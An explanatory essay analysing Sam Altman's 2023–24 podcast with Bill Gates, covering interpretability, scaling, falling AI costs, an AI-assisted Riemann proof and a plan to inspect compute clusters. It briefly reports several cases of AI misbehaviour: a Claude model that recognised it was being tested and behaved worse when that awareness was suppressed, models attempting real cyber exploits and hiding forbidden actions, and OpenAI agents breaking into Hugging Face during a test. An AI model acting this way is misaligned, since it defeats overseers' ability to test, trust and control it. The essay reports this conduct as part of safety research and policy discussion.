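# Sam Altman's January 2024 conversation with Bill Gates on "Unconfuse Me"

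## The episode and the circumstances of its recording

On 11 January 2024 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, released a podcast conversation with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the chatbot whose launch in November 2022 set off the current wave of public interest in artificial intelligence. Metacast's *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates* lists the episode as the sixth in the series, with a running time of 33 minutes. They discussed whether anybody understands how AI models work, how fast the models will improve, how governments might control the most powerful ones, and what will happen to jobs and people's sense of purpose if the models become good enough.

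In the blurb to Gates Notes' *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates*, Gates describes the premise of the series: when he cannot solve a problem, he talks to people who know more about it, which he calls "getting unconfused". His earlier guests included Sal Khan, the founder of the online school Khan Academy, and the musician Questlove, who talked about plant-based food. The guest just before Altman was Yejin Choi, a computer scientist who explained how researchers train the kind of AI that OpenAI sells.

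Wallstreetcn's *比尔·盖茨对话OpenAI Altman*, a bilingual page on a Chinese financial news site, has the complete English transcript, which it credits to Gates's WeChat account. After a short call and an introduction, Gates begins with the puzzle of where the works of Shakespeare sit inside a model. Altman recalls OpenAI's early models and names the milestones he expects over the next two years. They then discuss regulation, followed by productivity, jobs and robots. They break to talk about phone apps and a record Altman brought, Max Richter's reworking of Vivaldi's *Four Seasons*, which he had played a lot while starting OpenAI. After the music, they turn to the heaviest subject, what purpose people will have once machines outdo them. The last part is lighter and more about business, covering the falling cost of running the models, competitors, OpenAI's staff, and the advice each man gives most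 often.

### Some vocabulary

Gates and Altman use several technical terms without explaining them. A language model is a neural network (a very large web of simple calculations) that engineers have trained to predict text. Gates and Altman are mostly talking about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in the spring of 2023. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a sentence, GPT-4 calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. It repeats this several hundred times to write a page of prose.

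The output of each round depends on the model's weights, the numbers inside the network. They start out more or less random. During training, software runs the network on enormous amounts of text, compares its predictions with the words that came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. GPT-4 is, fairly literally, the set of numbers left at the end. This is why Gates can tell Altman "We know the numbers" while admitting that he does not understand what they encode.

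Altman speaks of future systems with 100,000 or a million times the "compute power" of GPT-4. The phrase is imprecise, but he most likely means training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP).

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. By Altman's account, GPT-4 was far from AGI. The systems of the day could do tasks, he says, but "certainly can't do jobs". OpenAI exists to build AGI, and its models have changed a great deal since the interview. In October 2026 it was rolling out GPT-6.1 Terra, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

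### Two recordings on either side of a crisis

Gates and Altman recorded the main conversation before Altman briefly lost his job, then recorded the call that opens the episode after he got it back.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". According to reports, the board acted because of complaints from senior staff, led by the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the chief technology officer Mira Murati, about his handling of AI safety, his commercial push and alleged lying. Emmett Shear, whom the board made chief executive for a few days, denied that a disagreement over safety was the cause. After 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, Altman returned on 22 November under a mostly new board. Outside lawyers who investigated the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour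 "did not mandate removal". Two months later Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed him, said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

The main conversation was recorded before Altman's firing and so does not discuss it. In a call added afterward, Gates asks only how Altman and the team are doing. Altman replies that it has "been so crazy", that people say the team has never felt more productive, and that the affair was "a real moment of growing up for us". Gates then tells listeners that the conversation will not cover the firing but that they will hear about Altman's commitment to "a safe and responsible AI".

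That description is generous. Nearly all of what Altman says about safety in the main talk concerns rules that an outside body might one day impose on much larger systems. He does not describe how OpenAI tests its own models or who inside the company can stop a release, and Gates does not ask, although Altman's conduct inside the company had reportedly worried his colleagues.

The splice can also mislead in smaller ways. Late in the talk, Gates remarks that "in these frenzied times" Altman is still holding on to an incredible team. Gates said this before the staff revolt, but anyone hearing it in January 2024 would naturally take it as a comment on the revolt.

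### When they recorded the main talk

Neither man gives a date, so it has to be inferred from what they mention. The most useful clue is Altman's statement that OpenAI has "launched images and audio" and that the response was much stronger than expected. OpenAI announced both features for ChatGPT on 25 September 2023, in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), and said that paying subscribers would get them over the following two weeks. The recording was therefore almost certainly made no earlier than the last days of September, and October is a better guess because Altman already knew how people had reacted.

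Two other remarks are consistent with this but don't narrow it further. Altman mentions "a big trip around the world this year". OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023) records that he visited 25 cities over four weeks in May and June 2023, so the remark establishes little more than the year. Gates recalls a "Senate Education Session" that both men attended with about 30 senators. This best matches the closed-door forum on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held on 13 September 2023. Confino (2023) names both Gates and Altman among the people Schumer invited. But Schumer told reporters that more than 60 senators came to the morning session, according to Axios (2023), which also mentions a further session planned for that afternoon. Gates may have misremembered the number of senators, or he may have had a smaller briefing in mind.

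The conversation was recorded by 17 November at the latest, and probably before 6 November, when OpenAI held its first developer conference. Crouse (2023) reported in *OpenAI DevDay* that the company announced a cheaper and more capable version of GPT-4 there, and tools for building customised versions of ChatGPT. In the interview Altman talks about customisation as something still to come ("We'll make all that possible") and says that OpenAI has not had as much time to bring down the cost of GPT-4. It would be odd for him to say this just after announcing progress on both. He also puts OpenAI's staff at about 500, well below the 770 of late November, although a round number given from memory is weak evidence.

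Altman and Gates most likely recorded the conversation in October 2023 or the first days of November. If so, the forecasts should be judged from then. Altman's milestones for the next two years would fall due by autumn 2025, and the scientific understanding of the models that Gates expects within five years would fall due by autumn 2028.

### What Gates and Altman brought to it

Gates was not a neutral host. Microsoft, the company he co-founded, had put $13 billion into OpenAI by the summer of 2023, and Gates had been working with it since 2016, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft described the relationship as a "deep partnership" when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a surprise appearance during Altman's speech at the November conference. Nadella later mediated the talks over Altman's return and had a job ready for him at Microsoft in case they failed.

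In the interview, Altman and Gates both praise OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, but neither discusses what Microsoft might want in return. Altman says OpenAI took four and a half years to launch its first product and needed more money for research before then than Silicon Valley investors would have provided. He is grateful to Microsoft for investing so long before OpenAI had revenue. Gates gives Nadella "incredible credit" for seeing how a research organisation and a large software company could work together.

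Gates also tells Altman near the start that he "was very skeptical" and did not expect ChatGPT to get so good. He told the story at more length on a Microsoft Research podcast about two years after GPT-4 came out. He had begun visiting OpenAI soon after its founding and had seen GPT-2 (an early language model), a robot arm meant to match human dexterity, and software that played the video game *Dota*. Even after GPT-3, he did not think a language model would learn the way a person does from reading a biology book. As a test, he would accept that a model had stored the knowledge in a usable form if it could get the top mark on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit.

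According to Gates's March 2023 essay, reprinted by SHRM as *The Age of AI has Begun*, he set the challenge in mid-2022 and expected it to take OpenAI two or three years. The team returned in September and gave its model 60 multiple-choice questions from the exam. The model got 59 right, then wrote outstanding answers to the open-ended questions. On the podcast, Gates remembers the gap as about six months and places the demonstration at a dinner in his house. The essay is probably more reliable on the timing because it was written closer to the event. Gates also recalls on the podcast that the model got one answer totally wrong, and that the guests at first assumed the mistake was theirs because the model had done so well.

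Sébastien Bubeck, then a researcher at Microsoft, says that in the same months he brought Gates a problem he thought no model of this type could solve. He had spent a year trying to prove mathematically that such models could never reason. Gates suggested trying the problem on the new model OpenAI had just shown him, and the model solved it immediately.

By the autumn of 2023, Gates had set OpenAI an exam of his own choosing and watched it pass. The experience made him a well-informed interviewer and left him with a lot of admiration for the people he was questioning, which is audible throughout the episode.

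Altman had run Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm that funded Reddit, Dropbox and Airbnb in their early days. He knew more than Gates did about what OpenAI was about to release, and he had recently spent weeks talking to heads of state about regulation. He also had a product to sell, which he said gave users "way more than 20 bucks' worth of value" for $20 a month.

### How people received it

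Axios had the episode before its release. Its article, *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT*, put Gates's surprise in the headline but gave most of its space to regulation. Other outlets chose the parts that suited their readers. Jackson's *Sam Altman calls brief ouster 'a real moment of growing up'*, for Business Insider, focused on the added call, a tiny part of the episode. MSPoweruser's *Bill Gates sits down with OpenAI's Sam Altman to discuss AI* (2024) announced that ChatGPT would get video support, based only on Altman's words "Eventually video". The firing remained the bigger story, and six days after the release Fortune (2024) was reporting Altman's account of it from the World Economic Forum in Davos.

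The sharpest criticism came from readers of Slashdot, a technology news site. Much of the thread under Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'* digressed into copyright law and the quality of GPT-4. But one reader objected that Altman was facing "one of his big investors" and wanted a journalist who would not "just lob softballs" and would investigate the turmoil at OpenAI. Another called the interview "investor fodder".

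The complaint is imprecise about the money. The documented investment in OpenAI is Microsoft's. Fortune counted Gates among Altman's "backers", but the word may only mean support and isn't evidence of a personal stake. The underlying point still holds, because Gates had good reason to want OpenAI to do well.

The criticism that Gates asked easy questions is also mostly fair. On competition, he asks whether it is "kind of a fun thing" that so many people are working on AI at once. When Altman mentions copyright as an issue for regulators, Gates doesn't follow up, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in the answer. The added call is the weakest part, because by then Gates knew about the firing and could have asked why it happened. In his defence, he never presented the series as journalism, and a hostile interviewer might well have learned less from Altman about the technology.

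The one clear exception comes when Altman proposes a global regulator. Gates objects that countries cooperate badly on dangerous things and asks whether any slowdown would be hard to enforce. Altman concedes the point about slowdowns, then makes the most concrete proposal in the episode, inspections of the world's few largest computing facilities. Axios also noticed the change of tone, writing that Gates "pressed him on just what he wants". Gates got that answer with a single follow-up question, which makes it harder to excuse his not asking one about OpenAI's own safety work.

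## Whether the models can be understood, and how fast they would improve

Gates begins the main conversation by saying it bothers him that he can watch a computer multiply the numbers inside GPT-4 but has no idea where in them Shakespeare is encoded. He asks whether anyone will find out, and Altman answers, "A hundred percent."

In Wallstreetcn's transcript, Altman bases his argument on a comparison with the brain. He says a brain is also a mass of connected neurons, but nobody is going to slice up a living one to watch the connections change, whereas "we can perfectly x-ray" a neural network. He mentions "very good work" in interpretability, the research that tries to explain what the numbers inside a model represent and how they produce its behaviour. But he admits that current understanding is low, and says this is "even less satisfying" when researchers can run any test they want.

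### What the x-ray shows

Altman is right that OpenAI's engineers have access to GPT-4 that no neuroscientist has to a person's brain. They can read every weight, record every intermediate result, change any number and run the same sentence again. But Gates already had the numbers in mind and was asking what they represent, which is a separate problem. Predicting what a model will do in a situation nobody has tried is a further problem. For example, a researcher could correctly label a pattern inside a model "Shakespearean English" and still not know whether the model will misquote *Hamlet*.

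Suppose, for example, that a network has only two numbers to keep track of three things: Shakespeare, cookery and tax law. Researchers call these things features. The network can't give each feature its own number, but the two numbers define a point in a plane, so it can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. Shakespeare is then the point (1, 0), cookery is (−0.5, 0.87) and tax law is (−0.5, −0.87).

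To measure how strongly a feature is present, you multiply the current point by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the results. If Shakespeare is the only active feature, the readings are 1 for Shakespeare and −0.5 for each of the others, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. Discarding the negative readings gives the right answer. But if all three features are active, they cancel out to (0, 0) and every reading is zero, so the scheme works only when most features are absent most of the time.

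Someone with a perfect x-ray who saw that the first number was −0.5 couldn't tell whether it meant cookery or tax law, because no single number identifies a feature. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, showed that small networks learn arrangements like this without anyone designing them. Large models seem to do the same with thousands of numbers and perhaps millions of features. GPT-4's knowledge of Shakespeare is probably spread across many weights that are also used for other things.

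### Understanding "within the next five years"

Gates is "pretty sure" that people will understand the encoding within five years. Counting from autumn 2023, that means by autumn 2028, and a little over three of those years have passed.

Altman soon sounded less confident. At a summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, in May 2024, he said that OpenAI "certainly" had not solved interpretability. He argued that we don't understand people neuron by neuron either, yet we can ask them to explain themselves. He had told Gates that the brain was harder to understand than a neural network, but now he cited our limited understanding of the brain as a reason to be relaxed about not understanding the network.

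A week later OpenAI published its most ambitious attempt to answer Gates's question. The method, a sparse autoencoder, is meant to undo the kind of packing in the toy example. Researchers record the numbers inside a model as it reads a lot of text. They then train a second, simpler network to rebuild each recorded set of numbers by adding up a few entries from a very long list of directions. Ideally, each entry corresponds to one recognisable idea, which the researchers can check by looking at the passages that activate it. OpenAI's list for GPT-4 had 16 million entries, including ones for rhetorical questions and for rising prices, but it still missed a lot of what GPT-4 was doing. When the researchers replaced the original numbers in GPT-4 with the rebuilt ones, its performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

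The following year was discouraging. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests. By December the team had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" as its main project and turned to solving particular safety problems and measuring whether the solutions worked, as Smith and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after that paper appeared, Nanda (2025) described a case that had influenced him, in which researchers learned something important about a model without understanding most of it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour, the model often wrote that it was probably in a test. The researchers found internal directions connected with the idea of being tested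 and suppressed them, and in some tests the model then behaved worse.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main goal used to be "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks, but that over the past year its priorities have "shifted substantially" towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. The change is partly a response to urgent problems. Claude models have attempted cyber exploits against real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to work out why. The models are also getting harder to monitor by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring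 than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The research has continued. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and described a new version of them. A newer technique, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting a model's internal states into clusters and mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. Their version more reliably picked up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the result like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. A more basic problem is that researchers can find a feature and still not know whether turning it up will change what the model does. Anthropic's May update reports that the feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict this.

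Researchers could find and use some of the concepts in a model well before Gates's deadline, but his forecast was about understanding the encoding, and it looks likely to fail. Two of the leading teams no longer treat full understanding as their main near-term goal, and the models they study keep getting more complicated. The forecast could still come true, mainly because AI now does research too and could speed this work up a lot in the two years that remain.

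### What the understanding is for

Gates wants to understand the models because doing so would improve "training efficiency and accuracy". Altman agrees, and says the little OpenAI does understand has already helped it improve them. Neither mentions using that understanding to catch a model that misbehaves, although the safety audits Altman proposes later in the conversation would be much more informative if auditors could do so.

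People who worry about AI safety object that if understanding a network mainly helps engineers build a stronger one, interpretability could bring forward the dangers it is supposed to reduce. The objection has some basis, since in 2022 researchers at Stanford designed a new kind of language model partly around tasks borrowed from interpretability research.

The usual reply is that capability has grown quickly without much help from interpretability, while some safety problems are very hard to solve without it. On this view, stopping the research would slow capability gains only a little and would leave developers relying on what the models write about themselves. The record since 2023 mostly supports this. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind now choose projects for their use in safety, and the big gains in capability came from larger training runs and new training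 methods. But companies don't publish everything that helps them train better models, so the objection is difficult to rule out.

Altman's history of OpenAI fits the reply better than Gates's hopes. He says the person who built GPT-1 had no deep understanding of why it worked, and "then we got the scaling laws." These are measured patterns that predict how a model's prediction error falls as data, model size and computation grow. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error was roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05, provided that model size and data grew in step. Ten times the compute therefore cut the error by about 11%. This relationship held over many orders of magnitude, and OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's final error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

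This is why Altman could promise Gates a demonstration before OpenAI had trained the model. The scaling laws let OpenAI predict that GPT-4 would be better, but not in what ways. They forecast a model's average error over a lot of text, not which exams it will pass or how it will respond when someone asks it to do something illegal.

### The two-year milestones

Gates asks what to expect in the next two years, a period that ended in autumn 2025. Altman names speech, images and "eventually video", then better reasoning, reliability and personalisation.

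He did well on the first group. In May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o, which handled speech directly and answered in about a third of a second on average. OpenAI also previewed a video generator, Sora, in February 2024 and released it that December. By October 2025, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* described the Sora app as "viral".

Personalisation also arrived more or less as Altman described it. He wanted a model that could use your email, your calendar and your preferences for booking appointments. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of earlier conversations, and in 2025 it let users connect ChatGPT to Gmail and Google Calendar.

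Reliability improved less. In September 2025 OpenAI researchers published results for two small models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. It answered no more questions correctly than o4-mini, but it was far better at declining those it couldn't answer. That matters a good deal to anyone who relies on the answers, though the model was still wrong more often than right.

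### More computation for harder questions

While discussing reasoning as a milestone, Gates points out that GPT-4 does essentially the same calculation for every new word, and suspects that hard mathematics might need "transformations an arbitrary number of times". Altman says that "some sort of adaptive compute" is needed at a minimum, which means using more computation on hard questions than on easy ones. Gates gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Altman says that it "deserves a lot of compute", and Gates replies that it gets the same amount as the word "The".

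OpenAI's answer came in September 2024 with o1, the first of its reasoning models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train o1 to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. A language model makes a pass through its network for each token, and each later pass can use what the earlier ones wrote. The computation per token stays roughly the same, but o1 does more computation on a hard question because it writes many pages of working instead of a few lines. This did not need the more complex "control logic" that Gates had imagined.

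OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and that o1 solved 74%. Altman may have known that this kind of improvement was coming. Within weeks of the recording, Reuters reported that an internal OpenAI project called Q* was showing promise in mathematics.

Altman also describes a cruder way to use computation. He says that if you ask GPT-4 most questions 10,000 times, one of the answers "is probably pretty good", but the model can't always identify which. If this means that each answer independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being good, the chance of at least one good answer is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%, which fits his "probably". Reaching 95% would take about 30,000 answers.

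Picking out the good answer is the harder part. If a judge always recognises a good answer but wrongly accepts 1% of bad ones, it will accept about 101 out of 10,000 answers that include only one good one. A random choice from those 101 is right about 1% of the time, even though the judge is about 99% accurate. When a model is already fairly good, a decent selector can help considerably. In OpenAI's results for o1, taking the most common of 64 answers raised the model's AIME score from 74% to 83%, and using a trained scoring system to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

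### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's staff asked Claude to try to resolve the hypothesis. After a first run failed, they told it to "believe in yourself", according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (further copies of the model, each with its own task) and produced 31 million tokens. If every token takes about the same computation, that is some 31 million times the computation needed to produce "The". Anthropic reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis but unintentionally produced a new result on a related problem. Howlett's (2026) article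 in *Scientific American* was headlined *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*.

Three months later Claude and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the primary account, a four-page note that Alpöge posted on 20 November. Alpöge writes that he chose the line of attack and found the right setting for it, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof derives from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who had settled a related problem using polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing, so Claude proposed imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that carry information from one family of highly symmetric functions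 to another. For a sum over primes of length X, the chain would have length √X.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein used a second program to check all 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on and found no errors.

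This is Altman's 10,000-answers problem with a nearly perfect way to check the answers. Fatigue and plausible style don't affect a Lean checker, so a system can make a huge number of attempts and keep only what works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test". That includes a lot of mathematics and programming, but much less of fields like medicine or politics, where it can take years to find out whether an answer was good.

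The proof also leaves mathematicians roughly where Gates was with Shakespeare. They can inspect every line and know that it works, but nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain it from end to end, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026). A version in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not prove them.

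### "The stupidest the models will ever be"

Altman tells Gates that the technology will be on "a very steep improvement curve" for at least five or ten years, and that "these are the stupidest the models will ever be". The second claim is trivially safe, since a company can always keep its best model, even though individual updates do go wrong. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. The claim about steep improvement is a real forecast, and so far it has held up very well. In 2023 Altman said that GPT-4 could reason "in only extremely limited ways". Three years later AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which he and Gates had used as their example of an extremely hard problem. Most people expected slower progress. Mowshowitz notes that the forecasting site Metaculus still put a solution in 2035 just before the proof was announced, and in the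 2040s as recently as July.

Altman now talks about the pace of improvement with less ease. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he wrote on 30 November 2026 that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". He would let the limits rise as safety measures improve.

### The falling cost

Altman says that OpenAI cut the cost of running GPT-3 by a factor of 40 in "three and a little bit years". Over 3.3 years, that is about a threefold improvement each year. Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, works out to about 1.4-fold a year, so Altman's description, "way better than Moore's Law", is fair. OpenAI's public prices roughly support his figure. In late 2020 it charged 6 cents per 1,000 tokens for the largest GPT-3, and the replacement it offered in 2023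 cost 0.2 cents, a 30-fold drop.

Altman overstates the case when he calls this the steepest cost reduction of any technology he knows. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million in autumn 2007 to under $8,000 in autumn 2011, on average more than fivefold a year.

AI prices then fell faster. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, which users preferred to the original GPT-4 in blind comparisons, at 15 cents and 60 cents. The price had fallen at least 100-fold in 16 months. In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. GPT-5, a far stronger model than GPT-4, cost $1.25 and $10 when it launched in August 2025.

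Altman also says that the current cost is "the highest it will ever be", but this holds only for a fixed level of ability. People who want the best model have often paid more since. OpenAI introduced a $200-a-month subscription in December 2024, ten times the price Altman was praising, and in March 2025 it charged developers $600 per million output tokens for o1-pro. Adaptive compute also makes the price per token a poor guide to the price of an answer, because a hard question can use millions of tokens. The failed summer attempt on the Riemann hypothesis would have cost about $775 in output tokens alone at the $25 per million that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

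## The dangers they named and the proposal for international inspectors

After the music, Gates lists three things that worry him about AI at or beyond human level. In Wallstreetcn's transcript, the first is "that a bad guy is in control of the system", a problem he hopes will stay small if good people have equally powerful systems. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. He is "less concerned about that", though he doesn't say why, and is glad other people worry about it. The third, which gets most of his time, is what purpose people will have left.

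Altman responds only to the third danger, partly because Gates dwells on it and hurries past the others. Still, it is strange that Altman says nothing about AI taking control in half an hour of conversation. A few months earlier, in May 2023, both men had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The commitment to safe AI that Gates promised listeners is hard to find in the main talk. Altman uses the word "safety" once, in the phrase "safety audit". He also says "aligned" once. AI researchers usually mean by this that a model does what its designers intend, but Altman means that OpenAI's staff agree about the mission. He never explains how anyone would get a very capable model to follow human intentions. He had something to report, too. In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a team to work on exactly this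 problem and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. (OpenAI dissolved the team the following May.)

### Inspectors for perhaps five clusters

Altman's plan for regulation would let each country decide what models may say and how copyright applies to them. A global body would deal only with "still hypothetical" systems with 100,000 or a million times the compute of GPT-4. He would model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites.

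When Gates presses him, Altman says the rules would apply to any compute cluster, meaning a large group of linked AI chips, above an "extremely high-power threshold". Given the cost, he expects there to be "maybe five in the world". Their owners would have to admit the equivalent of weapons inspectors, open the model to a safety audit, and pass tests during training and before deployment.

Most of this comes from OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman wrote in May 2023 with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever. It has the same IAEA comparison and the same exemption for speech. It also has two ideas that Altman left out of his conversation with Gates. One is that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. The other is that people need the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe, which the three men call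 "an open research question", and without an answer it is hard to know what an inspector should look for.

### Gates's objection

Gates replies that nuclear regulation works because everyone on the civilian side wants to share safety practices, but "you don't have that same thing" with weapons. He says that stopping the whole world from doing something dangerous would almost take a global government, and that countries already struggle to cooperate on climate and terrorism.

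He is right about the comparison's weak spot. Axios, covering the episode on its release day, described the IAEA as regulating nuclear weapons, which makes the precedent sound stronger than it is. The agency's inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian uranium and plutonium to make them. The five officially recognised nuclear powers voluntarily admit inspectors to some civilian sites but never show them a warhead. The largest AI clusters would mostly belong to companies in the United States and China, two of those five powers.

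The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better precedent for Altman's proposal. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under it for 13 years, so rivals can accept inspection when both want it. But the inspectors were counting objects the size of a lorry, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

Altman concedes that anything that "comes across as asking for a slowdown" will be really hard. He would instead tell countries to "do what you want", as long as they submit the biggest clusters to inspection. This is a decent answer to the political problem, because a government that refuses to fall behind might still agree to be inspected. But it doesn't solve the enforcement problem, so it only postpones Gates's question until a developer fails an audit. If a Chinese developer failed halfway through training, the agency could order it to stop, which would impose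 a slowdown on one country, or let it continue, which would make the audit pointless. When the IAEA finds a serious violation, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes.

### How far away the threshold was

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A system with 100,000 times as much would take 2 × 10^30 FLOP. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it would reach that level in log(100,000) ÷ log(4), or about 8.3 years. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, that would be the summer of 2031. Reaching a million times GPT-4's compute would take until 2033.

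The fourfold rate has held up fairly well in public estimates. Epoch estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. That is 25 times GPT-4's compute after 28 months, or almost exactly fourfold growth a year. If growth has continued at that rate, the largest runs today use a little under 200 times GPT-4's compute. Under Altman's proposal, taken literally, no system would qualify for inspection yet.

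Lawmakers have chosen much lower thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold GPT-4 had already exceeded. California's SB 53 starts at 10^26, five times what GPT-4 used. Altman's figure is 200,000 times the European threshold and 20,000 times the Californian one. Both laws also require less than he proposed. Developers must assess risks or publish safety plans, and must report serious incidents, but they don't have to pass an outside test before release.

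Altman also mixes up two quantities, describing the dangerous systems by their training compute but proposing to trigger inspections by the capacity of the cluster. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at 40% of its peak of about 10^15 operations a second, would perform roughly 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A cluster half the size could do the same in 200 days, so a developer could stay under a capacity limit and still train the same model by taking longer. Splitting the work between several sites would have a similar effect.

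An agency would therefore have to track both. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, issued around the time of the recording, told companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Would inspections catch the danger?

The plan assumes that the most dangerous systems are the ones trained with the most compute. This is roughly true of models built at the same time with the same methods, but less true as methods improve. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, and beat the original GPT-4 on most tests.

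Biology is a harder case. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used Evo models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 worked. These viruses are no danger to people, and Evo's developers had deliberately left out data on viruses that infect humans. But inspectors posted at the world's five largest clusters would have had no reason to look at the project.

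General-purpose models have also caused trouble well below Altman's threshold. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during an internal test. Altman had warned Gates that much smaller systems would sometimes go "probably pretty badly wrong" and that his plan would not prevent this. That concession covers most of Gates's first worry, because a terrorist doesn't need the most powerful model, only one that is good enough and easy to get.

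Altman has better support for his assumption that large clusters are few and easy to find. A gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces, and its cooling equipment is visible from space. Epoch tracks the biggest sites using satellite images and building permits, though finding a site doesn't reveal what is running inside it. In late 2025 it expected five sites in the United States to reach a gigawatt during 2026, so "maybe five" was a good guess for one country, if a gigawatt is the right threshold.

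The claim that rival states would agree looks much weaker. Altman tells Gates that he found "almost universal support" among heads of state in many of the countries that would have to take part. He doesn't say whether China was one of them, and a head of state can encourage a visitor without committing to anything. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The US government has been almost as wary of compulsory checks at home. In a June 2026 executive order, Trump asked companies to submit their strongest models for testing up to 30 days before release but ruled out turning this into a licensing requirement, according to the Seattle technology news site GeekWire. Since the government won't require its own companies to pass such tests, it is unlikely to let international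 inspectors do so.

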